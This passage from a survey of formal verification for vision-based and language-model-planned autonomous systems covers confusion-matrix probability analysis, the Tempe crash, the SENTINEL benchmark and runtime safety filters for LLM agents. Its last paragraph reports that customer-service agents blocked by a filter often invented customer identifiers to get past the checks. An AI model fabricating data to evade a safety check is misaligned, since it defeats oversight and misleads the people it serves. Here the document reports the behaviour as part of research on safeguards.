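Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, survey the alternatives. The survey's nine authors include all four researchers behind the assumption-generation study. The approaches differ mainly in what they put in place of the camera and the network:

| Approach | What represents the camera and network | What the result depends on |
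|---|---|---|
| Assumption generation | Any estimate at any time | The network satisfies the assumption, or a monitor enforces it |
| Probabilistic abstraction | Error rates measured on a set of images | The images are representative |
| Perception contracts | A relation between true states and estimates, fitted to data | The network's estimates stay within that relation |
| Geometric models | Mathematical models of the camera and a 3D scene | The real scene matches the model |
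| Generative models | A second neural network that produces plausible images | Its images cover what the camera would see |
| Simulation-based methods | The actual network, running in a simulator | The simulated runs are representative |

Researchers have applied several of these to taxiing aircraft. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used measured error rates to estimate how likely TaxiNet is to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) used separate error rates for bright and dark images.

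Perception contracts are the closest alternative to the local specifications. Both relate the true state to acceptable estimates, but engineers fit a contract to data from the actual network while ensuring that the rest of the system is safe under it. A contract is therefore more likely to describe what the network can achieve. Engineers have used contracts to find ranges of lighting and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe. Like local specifications, contracts are hard to monitor, because checking one directly requires the true state. Mitra and colleagues describe later work that reverses the contract to compute which true states could have led to an estimate, then uses the result to help the system recover during operation.

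A simpler contract sets the same error limit everywhere, but Mitra and colleagues consider this too restrictive when conditions vary. TaxiNet's errors also depend on the aircraft's state. It recognises a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52%. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates statistical error limits that vary with the state. In a standard test problem, where a car must climb out of a valley, these limits gave a much narrower range of possible movements than limits that depend only on time.

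Geometric and generative models keep the actual network in the proof, which makes the search harder. One geometric method took about an hour for its largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges. Simulation-based methods can handle much larger systems, including driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, but they generally find failures without proving that none remain.

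Assumption generation needs no images and doesn't depend on the size of the network or the weather. Mitra and colleagues identify retraining as an open problem for verification. The assumption stays the same when developers retrain the network, because it comes only from the controller and the aircraft's motion, but engineers have to test the new network against it.

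## A car near a pedestrian: when perception is only probably correct

No detector is right every time, so even a weak assumption such as "no two successive misses" is false on some real journeys, and a conditional guarantee doesn't cover those journeys. Engineers can instead measure how often perception errs and calculate how likely a safe outcome is. They first have to decide what counts as an error, which isn't obvious, as a fatal crash in 2018 shows.

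### What "correct" would have meant in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In its summary of the case, the NTSB notes that the road was dry and lit by street lights.

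The vehicle's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle (Fortune, 2019). It then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system could not predict her path correctly because the classification kept changing. The NTSB also found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, by which time it was too late to brake safely.

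As with the highway planner, whether the crash refutes the claim "if perception is correct, there is no accident" depends on what counts as correct perception:

| Perception is correct if the system | In Tempe | Does the crash refute the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| detects the person | Yes, from 5.6 seconds before the impact | Yes |
| classifies her as a pedestrian | Never | No, because the condition is false |
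| predicts that she will enter the car's path | Not until 1.2 seconds before the impact | No, because the condition is false |

The decision logic also contributed. *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Know Pedestrians Could Jaywalk* reports that Uber's engineers had apparently built in a one-second delay between detecting a likely crash and acting on it, because they worried about false alarms. That delay would have left only 0.2 of the final 1.2 seconds for braking. Checking the decision program alone could have exposed this problem, because with the delay even a perfect prediction has to arrive a second earlier. The last safeguard was a human operator, who braked only after the impact. WNYC reported that the Tempe police concluded she was watching a television show.

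### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, define correctness as classification. They replace the assumption that the detector is always right with its confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of object. The entry C(i, j) is the share of test samples of true class j that the detector labels as i, so each column adds up to 1. This is the matrix they use for their main example:

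| Detector's output | True: pedestrian | True: other object | True: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

They combine the matrix with the car's controller to get a Markov chain. This is a transition system in which every step has a probability. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. The construction works as follows:

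1. Fix what is really beside the road, for example a pedestrian.
2. For each state of the car and each possible output of the detector, work out which state the controller would move to.
3. Give that step the probability of the output, taken from the column for the true class. If several outputs lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability that a run of the chain satisfies the LTL formula.

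The probability of a step from s to s′ is the sum of C(y, x) over all outputs y that make the controller go from s to s′, where x is the true class. Badithela and colleagues prove that, given the matrix, the probability computed from the chain equals the probability for the system itself. The detector can be any size because only its matrix enters the model.

#### The car and the sidewalk

The road has 65 cells, and the pedestrian, if there is one, stands on the sidewalk beside cell 57. The car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and it can change by at most 1 at each step. There are three requirements:

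- G(stopped at 56 → pedestrian): the car doesn't stop at cell 56 unless there is a pedestrian.
- G((pedestrian ∧ at 56 or beyond) → stopped at 56): if there is a pedestrian, the car stops at cell 56 and goes no further.
- G ¬(stopped before 56): the car never stops earlier.

As printed, the third formula also forbids stopping at cell 56, which would contradict the second formula. This is a misprint, because the range described in words ends at cell 55.

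At each step, the controller treats the latest output as correct. If the output is "empty", the car speeds up towards its maximum speed. If it is "other object", the car slows down, but not below a speed of 1. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a controller that a synthesis tool produced from the three requirements.

Suppose there is a pedestrian, and the car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10. It can stop in time only by slowing down at every step, which takes it through cells 11, 20, 28, 35, 41, 46, 50, 53 and 55 to cell 56. Each of the first nine outputs must therefore be "pedestrian" or "other object", since both slow the car. The tenth must be "pedestrian", because nothing else makes the car stop completely. The probability is

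(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

So with a detector that recognises pedestrians two times out of three, the car stops for them one time in eleven. No speed can raise that probability above 2/3 with this matrix, because to stop at cell 56 the car must be in cell 55 at speed 1 and get the output "pedestrian" at that moment, whatever happened before. A controller that remembered earlier outputs could do better.

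These figures are also for a car that stays stopped once it stops. If the car kept reading the detector while it waited, it would eventually get the output "empty" and drive on, violating the second requirement, so the probability of satisfying that requirement over an infinite run would be 0.

#### Speed, precision and recall

With a pedestrian present, the probability of stopping correctly falls as the maximum speed rises. For a given maximum, it also falls as the initial speed rises, apart from a slight increase between 9 and 10 when the maximum is 10. A fast car covers more ground per step, so it gets fewer outputs and less room to recover from a wrong one. With no pedestrian, a higher speed raises the probability of correct behavior because the car is less likely to stop by mistake. At a maximum speed of 1, a single wrong output in cell 55 stops the car beside a harmless object, so it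 passes correctly with probability 13/15, or about 0.87.

Developers usually judge detectors by recall and precision. For pedestrians, recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector labels as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other. Badithela and colleagues built a matrix for each of several pairs of recall and precision values and recomputed the probabilities with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop needlessly. In their formula, a recall of 0.99 with a precision of 0.6 means that the detector labels 33% of the other objects as pedestrians. No choice of recall and precision was best for all the requirements, so someone has to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian.

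Their precision figures also assume that pedestrians, other objects and empty sidewalks are equally common. On a road with few pedestrians, the same matrix would give lower precision.

#### Distance and groups of people

A single matrix treats a pedestrian 5 metres away like one 50 metres away. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) uses a separate matrix for each range of distances. It also proposes a matrix that counts statements, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", instead of objects. That statement is enough for a car to stop for a group of three people, so missing two of them does no harm.

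A test of this used a real detector, YOLOv3, on 85 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from the nuScenes data set. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 158 pedestrians, or 20%. Of the 85 images where all the annotated objects in this range were pedestrians, it detected at least one pedestrian in 22, or 26%. The car satisfied its requirements with a probability of only around 20%. Using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled this probability at low speeds, probably because the outputs that decide whether the car stops come at close range, where the detector works best.

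Badithela and colleagues give three reasons for the low figures: the detector used only camera images, its developers had trained it on a different data set, and the analysis didn't track objects from one image to the next. The results therefore show how much the choice of matrix matters, but they don't measure how safe a modern car is. The researchers also left out detections that matched no annotated object, so the matrices contain no false alarms on empty roads and can't be used to estimate how often this detector would make the car stop when nothing is there.

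### Why two chances may be little better than one

Both studies assume that the pedestrian stands still and that each output is drawn from the matrix independently of earlier outputs. The Tempe crash shows how badly the second assumption can fail. If that system had classified Herzberg ten times a second, with an independent 2/3 chance of "pedestrian" each time, the chance of 56 failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 10²⁶. In reality the failures had a common cause, a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

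Suppose the braking car's detector misses a near obstacle 1% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The original car needs one detection, at distance 2, so it crashes with probability 0.01. The redesigned car, which survives a single miss, crashes only if the detector misses at both distance 3 and distance 2. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a miss at distance 3 is followed by a miss at distance 2 half the time, it is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

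| Misses in a row that cause a crash | Crash probability, independent misses | Crash probability, each miss followed by another half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 |

The redesign makes the car a hundred times safer if the misses are independent, but only twice as safe if they aren't. With the correlated detector, the car would have to survive seven misses in a row to bring the probability of a crash below 0.0001.

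These detectors have the same confusion matrix. If the correlated one misses about 0.5% of the time after a correct output and 50% of the time after a miss, it still misses 1% of all near obstacles. Engineers can find the difference only by testing sequences of images. They can then include it in the Markov chain by making each output depend on whether the previous one was a miss. This adds no states, because the braking car's state already contains the detector's output.

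The probabilities above are for one obstacle. If encounters are independent, a crash probability of 0.0001 per obstacle gives a 9.5% chance of at least one crash over 1,000 obstacles, and 0.005 gives a 99.3% chance. Over an unlimited number of obstacles, either car will crash with probability 1. G ¬crash has no time limit, so a useful probabilistic guarantee has to state how many encounters or steps it covers.

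### Separate error rates for light and dark

Lighting is one common cause of errors that engineers can model directly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the images for TaxiNet, the network that guides a taxiing aircraft, into bright and dark ones. The network estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Its errors in the dark are also lopsided. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network reported it as turned to the same side in 621 dark images and reported its heading correctly in 499.

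A scenario is a lighting condition that lasts for 20 steps, with its own confusion matrix and Markov chain. From each chain, the researchers compute a summary with two parts. The vector b gives the probability of leaving the permitted range during the scenario, for each starting state. The matrix A gives the probability of ending in each permitted state without having left the range. If one scenario follows another, the total probability of failure is

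b₁ + A₁b₂,

which is the chance of failing in the first plus the chance of surviving it and then failing in the second. Computing the summaries took 80 seconds, and the researchers can then combine them for a sequence of any length with almost no further work. Running the model checker PRISM on a single chain for 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps. At least 90% of runs start as described, and the rest may start in any permitted state.

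| Lighting | Start on the centre line, heading straight | Start near the centre, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row is for lighting that changes at random at each step. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line, the row's figure is about ten times the true one in bright light and little more than half the true one in the dark, so it is not accurate for either condition.

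Nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change, so the researchers also prove a bound for every order of scenarios. Suppose that from any starting distribution that meets some condition, each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and the runs that survive end in a distribution that meets the condition again. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright and dark scenarios, they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. The bound applies only to starting distributions from which neither scenario alone fails more than 30.6% of the time, so the table can contain a higher figure for two dark scenarios. For bright light alone, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives 9.6% for ten scenarios. They note that such bounds aren't tight and that their figures come from very simplified models.

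Their other case is a simulated race car that reads its position from a laser scanner. The scenarios are track segments, and a failure means hitting the edge or taking more than 30 steps over a segment. With a good start, the probability of failure is at most 6.9% over four right turns in a row and at most 33.8% over four left turns. The car never fails on straight segments, however many there are. The researchers suggest that a designer might accept a clockwise track but not an anticlockwise one. However, they still assume that the controller always identifies the kind of segment correctly.

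Within a scenario, the method assumes that the network's output depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's modeled state. Persistent lighting therefore no longer causes a problem, but a dirty lens still would. An expert has to identify the relevant conditions beforehand and supply representative images for each. Dusk, for example, would need its own set. The method also treats the measured error rates as exact, so it gives no confidence levels.

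### How certain are the error rates?

A 1% miss rate could come from 1 miss in 100 images or 100 misses in 10,000. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4% in the first case and from about 0.8% to 1.2% in the second. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, carry this uncertainty through to the guarantee. Their method has three steps:

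1. Measure the errors in each region of the state space and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. With confidence 1 − α, the true probabilities lie within the intervals.
2. Build a model with these intervals in place of exact probabilities, called an interval Markov decision process. The model checker picks the worst values within the intervals, and the worst next state wherever a region is too coarse to determine it. The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.
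3. Collect new data where the system will operate. Use Bayesian statistics to compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there also lie within the intervals.

The guarantee is therefore nested. With confidence 1 − α in the training data, the system succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − β of its runs. In the new environment, the confidence is 1 − γ instead. Wider intervals make the first and third steps easier to satisfy but weaken the result of the second.

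#### A waypoint and a valley

In one case study, a simulated agent has to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% at the far corner to 84% close to the waypoint. The agent succeeded every time in four simulated data sets, so the guarantee is conservative.

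The guarantee also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The main results are much lower even though they also use half-unit tiles, and the paper doesn't explain why. The comparison may have used a different starting point.

For the third step, the researchers added a constant error to the estimates. When the added error was large enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less, 1 − γ fell to 0. Without any added error, 1 − γ was between 65% and 78%. This separates the two groups perfectly, but the test left out the harder cases, where the added error was smaller and the researchers could not clearly label it as inside or outside the model.

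The other case study is the standard problem of a car that must climb out of a valley. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. The reported guarantee is 99.91% from two starting points. In both, the car is already on the final slope at or near its top speed, only a few steps from the goal, so the result doesn't show that the method can verify the whole climb. Peper and colleagues name model size as their main limitation.

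#### What the confidence levels cover

The values of 1 − γ are medians over all the tiles, so the match could be worse in up to half of them. The theorem about new environments applies to the most conservative version of the method, which uses the worst tile. The researchers avoided that version in practice because tiles with few data points would dominate it, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the reported medians.

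The value of α needs similar care. As printed, the procedure adjusts the intervals for the number of possible estimates in one tile but not for the number of tiles, so with 576 tiles, the confidence that every interval is right could be well below 95%. It also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once. If a detector had no misses in 100 images, the procedure would leave misses out of the model, even though the standard interval allows a miss rate of up to 3.6%.

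The intervals also don't account for correlated errors, because the method assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state and fresh noise. Take the braking car that crashes after two misses, and suppose that 1 of 100 images showed a miss. The highest miss rate in the interval is 5.4%, so the method limits the crash probability to 0.3%. But if the true miss rate is 1% and half of all misses are followed by another, the true crash probability is 0.5%. Collecting 10,000 images widens the gap, since the narrower interval lowers the claimed limit to about 0.015% while the true probability stays the same.

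Checking a new environment also requires data from it, with the true state recorded for every estimate. If everyone in the Tempe recordings had used a crosswalk, the check could have passed without testing how the system classified a person who crossed elsewhere.

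## Household robots planned by language models: temporal logic without a full model

Most of the decision programs in the earlier cases follow rules that people can read. Some newer household robots get their plans from a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text. For example, when a user asks the robot to heat some corn, software gives the model a description or images of the kitchen, and the model generates a list of actions. The rules behind that list aren't written in any source code, and the same request can produce a different list the next time.

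Much of the conditional guarantee remains when a language model does the planning. The formula G(stove_on → ¬paper_near_stove) describes the kitchen, so it applies whatever kind of planner controls the robot. An engineer can still state the perception assumption, for example that the description of the kitchen is accurate, but can no longer prove that every run satisfies the formula. AJPF could run the rescue robot's program on every combination of a few inputs, but nobody can list every possible description of a kitchen and every reply the model might give to it.

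Formulas about beliefs also lose their clear meaning, because a language model has no list of beliefs that a model checker could read. Engineers can check only the model's inputs, its outputs and the robot's resulting actions.

Limiting the language model's role can preserve the proof. In LIMP, a system described in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), software translates the user's instruction into LTL, and a planner then constructs behaviour that satisfies the formula. The behaviour is correct relative to the formula, the model of the robot's actions, and the grounding, which matches phrases such as "the red mug" to objects in the scene. The guarantee still depends on accurate perception, but it also depends on an accurate translation.

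### Rules, plans and movements in SENTINEL

SENTINEL, a framework from October 2025, tests robots whose planner is a language model. It uses temporal logic to check the model's understanding of a safety rule, the plan the model writes and the robot's resulting movements.

The rules come from a database in which experts label household objects with general hazards, such as "liquid" or "dangerous appliance". Four experts wrote LTL templates for these hazards, and software fills in the objects present in each scene. These are three of the templates, with shortened names:

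| Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| When a fire source is on, do not place it next to something flammable | G(fire_on → ¬flammable_next_to_fire) |
| If a dangerous appliance is on, it must be turned off eventually | G(on → F off) |
| When an appliance is unplugged, it must be off until it is plugged in again | G(unplugged → (off U plugged_in)) |

SENTINEL tests a language model's understanding by giving it a rule in plain English and a list of permitted propositions, and asking it to write the rule as a formula. The answer counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the experts' formula.

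To test planning, SENTINEL has the language model produce a plan in VirtualHome, a simulator that represents a home mainly as objects and their states. It uses a search to confirm that available actions can connect the plan's steps, then checks the plan against the formulas.

Finally, a simulated robot carries out tasks in AI2-THOR, which models physical interactions in more detail. The developers prepared 211 scenes and ran each task five times.

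The table gives the results for the four strongest models, all from 2025. For the last two columns, the prompt included the safety rules as LTL formulas.

| Language model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that succeed safely | Movements that succeed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
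| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

Small models did far worse. Llama 3.1-8B translated 1.2% of the rules correctly, and 1.3% of its plans succeeded safely.

Each of the four models got at least 94.9% of the rules about order right, such as turning an appliance off after use. They did worse on rules that must hold at every moment, where GPT-5 got only 36.7% right. Conditional prohibitions caused most of the difficulty, because the model has to identify the condition and connect it to the right objects.

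Putting the formulas in the prompt helped with planning. Compared with a prompt that didn't mention safety, it raised the share of plans that succeeded safely by 4 to 11 percentage points for these four models. Most of that gain came from mentioning the rules at all, since plain English did nearly as well. When the robot had to carry out the actions, the effect was mixed:

| Language model | Safe, without and with formulas | Safe and successful, without and with formulas |
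|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.3%, 53.6% | 22.9%, 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.2%, 26.9% | 19.6%, 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5%, 30.7% | 20.1%, 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.4%, 34.9% | 21.0%, 15.0% |

All four models became safer, but three completed fewer tasks safely. Nothing forces a model to follow a formula that is only in its prompt.

#### How the robots failed

Poor perception doesn't explain most of these failures, because the software gave the language model a complete list of the objects, with their coordinates and properties, at the start of each task. The highway planner also had accidents despite having accurate information.

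Some robots put a phone in a sink or a lit candle beside toilet paper. Others failed because their plans looked harmless but didn't account for the space between objects. In one run, a robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet, which hit the bottle. Reversing the two actions might not have helped, because the open cabinet could then have blocked the robot from reaching the bottle.

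Long tasks were much harder than short ones. With the formulas in its prompt, GPT-5 safely completed 51.4% of short tasks but only 3.7% of long ones. When GPT-5 chose its actions one at a time, with a new image after each, instead of writing them all in advance, it safely completed 30.8% of long tasks. The improvement may have come from the images, the chance to reconsider, or both.

The safety rate alone can mislead, because a robot that achieves little can be very safe. Gemma-3-27B, which also received images, broke no rule in 87.6% of its long tasks but completed only 4.8% of them.

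### What a set of trajectories can prove

SENTINEL merges trajectories with the same starting state into a tree that branches where they differ. It then restates the rules in CTL, the branching-time logic that Yang and Holvoet used for warehouse robots. For a safety rule, checking the tree gives the same answer as checking the LTL formula on each trajectory. It is faster because SENTINEL examines each shared beginning only once. With 100 trajectories, the check took 0.82 seconds instead of 18.

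The tree covers only some of the robot's possible behaviours. Any violation in it really occurred in the simulator, but SENTINEL acknowledges that finding no violations gives no formal guarantee about other trajectories.

Five trajectories are also a small sample. If a robot breaks a rule in 20% of its runs, five independent runs will all be clean about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even 100 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. These figures assume that the process producing the runs stays the same, but a language model's behaviour changes with the prompt, the randomness setting and the version the provider serves.

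Liveness rules are also a problem because a trajectory that ends with the stove on doesn't show whether the robot would have turned it off later. The check needs either a convention for judging rules that are still unmet when the run ends, or a deadline. SENTINEL gives the example of requiring the oven to be off within 10 minutes.

A search of the full state space would avoid the sampling problem, but three obstacles stand in the way:

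- Household simulators aren't written for model checkers such as PRISM or Uppaal, and connecting them would take substantial engineering work.
- The search might be too slow even after that work.
- The language model isn't a fixed process that an engineer can describe once and then search.

The reduction techniques used for the braking car don't remove the third obstacle, because they need a description of the system to reduce.

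### Checks before and during action

SENTINEL looks for violations in simulation after they occur. Other researchers check a plan before the agent acts, or each action as the agent proposes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents planned by language models, both software agents and robots. Temporal logic appears in 13 of them (34%), more than any other formal method.

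That share is approximate. When three of the review's authors repeated part of the screening, they judged that three of the 13 studies fell outside the review's scope, because these translate language into logic but involve no agent. They also found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed.

By the review's count, 15 studies check before the agent acts, eight while it acts and six afterwards, while the rest have no defined time for checking. Advance checks can cover a whole plan, but only if the plan already exists. In one of these studies, GPT-5 classified whether plans met their requirements with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 96.3%. GPT-5 also generated transition systems from the plans, but nobody verified that they represented the plans correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that such methods have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions.

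Runtime checks suit agents that plan as they go. Agent-C, a 2025 system for software agents in retail and airline services, translates rules about the order of actions into logical conditions. A solver applies these conditions while the language model is writing its next action, so the model can't complete a forbidden one. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed 70.6% of its tasks, up from 66.1%, because Agent-C produces a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden action.

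ProbGuard, also from 2025, learns a Markov chain from earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule soon, and warns in advance. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

Some systems combine both kinds of check. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which first decides whether to authorise a robot's task and then checks invariants between the steps of its plan. Its developers tested it on 230 tasks.

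Dantas and colleagues conclude that checks made while an agent is acting can guarantee its behaviour only for a single step or a short stretch. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low" certainty, including the claim that such checks can achieve full compliance. Most of these claims rest on one or two studies in narrow settings.

### A wrong formula is as easy to prove as a right one

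All of these checks depend on the formula meaning what the user intended. If it doesn't, the robot can still do harm even when a model checker proves that the formula holds.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements from software documents and collected five translations of each from every model. Accuracy on the first attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%. Roughly 115 of the 450 formulas were wrong, but the researchers recorded only two syntax errors, so a syntax check alone would have missed nearly all the mistakes.

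In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement. For example, one requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula that requires the override to be available when neither condition holds, but doesn't forbid it when either does.

The same mistake is easy to make with a household rule. Suppose a robot may use the stove except when a child is in the kitchen. The prohibition should be written as G(child → ¬stove_on). The formula G(¬child → stove_allowed) only constrains times when no child is present, so a robot that cooks beside a child can satisfy it.

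Repeated attempts don't reliably expose such errors, since four of the six models translated the override requirement incorrectly all five times. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

A robot also has to connect the formula to real objects, a step called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested three existing translation tools on the whole task, including grounding. Their accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 60.1%, depending on the tool and the setting. The tools did well at the other steps, but poor grounding lowered their overall accuracy.

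Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. Dantas and colleagues cite an accuracy of 44.4% to 86.11% for nl2spec, a 2023 tool, depending on how it resolves ambiguity. *LTLGuard* (2026) explains that those tests accepted only the meaning an expert intended, and that some let users correct the translation. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the requirement, since an ambiguous sentence can have several correct translations.

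Experts also make mistakes. SENTINEL's template for unplugged appliances uses U, so it requires someone to plug the appliance in again. A robot that unplugs a toaster for good violates the formula, though not the rule as most people would understand it. W would express that rule better, but SENTINEL treats the experts' formula as the right answer, so it would mark a language model wrong for using W.

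A rule can also conflict with the task. In one of SENTINEL's cooking tasks, the goal is to end with the oven on and a saucepan on top of it, but a safety rule requires that any oven that is on eventually be off. If the final state lasts forever, no plan can satisfy both the goal and the rule.

Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that people inspect every formula containing an implication, and suggest software that draws formulas as timelines. People can also write a few short runs that should break the rule and check that the formula is false on each. A run in which the robot cooks beside a child would have exposed the mistake in the stove rule.

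### Enforcing the rules outside the language model

Engineers can still get a proof without modeling the language model. They assume that the planner may propose any action at any time, which covers everything a language model could do. A small conventional program between the planner and the motors rejects any action that would break a rule, much like the monitor on the taxiing aircraft. A model checker can verify this program against a simple model of the house.

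Temporal logic is useful even when nobody can predict the planner, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the language model understands the rules and remains valid when developers replace the model. The guarantee does require that the filter's information is correct, actions have their modeled effects, the formula expresses the intended rule, and a safe action is always available. The filter can keep a robot from lighting a stove, but it can't make the robot turn the stove off just by rejecting actions. That requires a rule with a deadline and a filter that can initiate actions itself.

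An experiment with SENTINEL shows how hard it is to meet these conditions in a home. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 trajectories was both safe and successful. In one, the robot carried the candle past a towel because the software that moves it doesn't account for fire hazards.

The developers added a filter that puts the candle out when it detects a flammable object nearby. The filter made some runs safe but failed on most of the tasks. It often didn't trigger because the robot's camera was pointing away from the flammable object. It also did nothing about other hazards, such as collisions with open doors. Putting the candle out would also defeat the purpose of a task that needs candlelight.

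Blocking unsafe actions can also leave the agent unable to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a 2026 study of customer-service agents built on two openly available language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A filter blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. Nobody has replicated these figures, and a household robot might behave differently. Agent-C avoided this problem in its own tests by offering a permitted alternative, but it replaces one action at a time and doesn't repair the rest of the plan.
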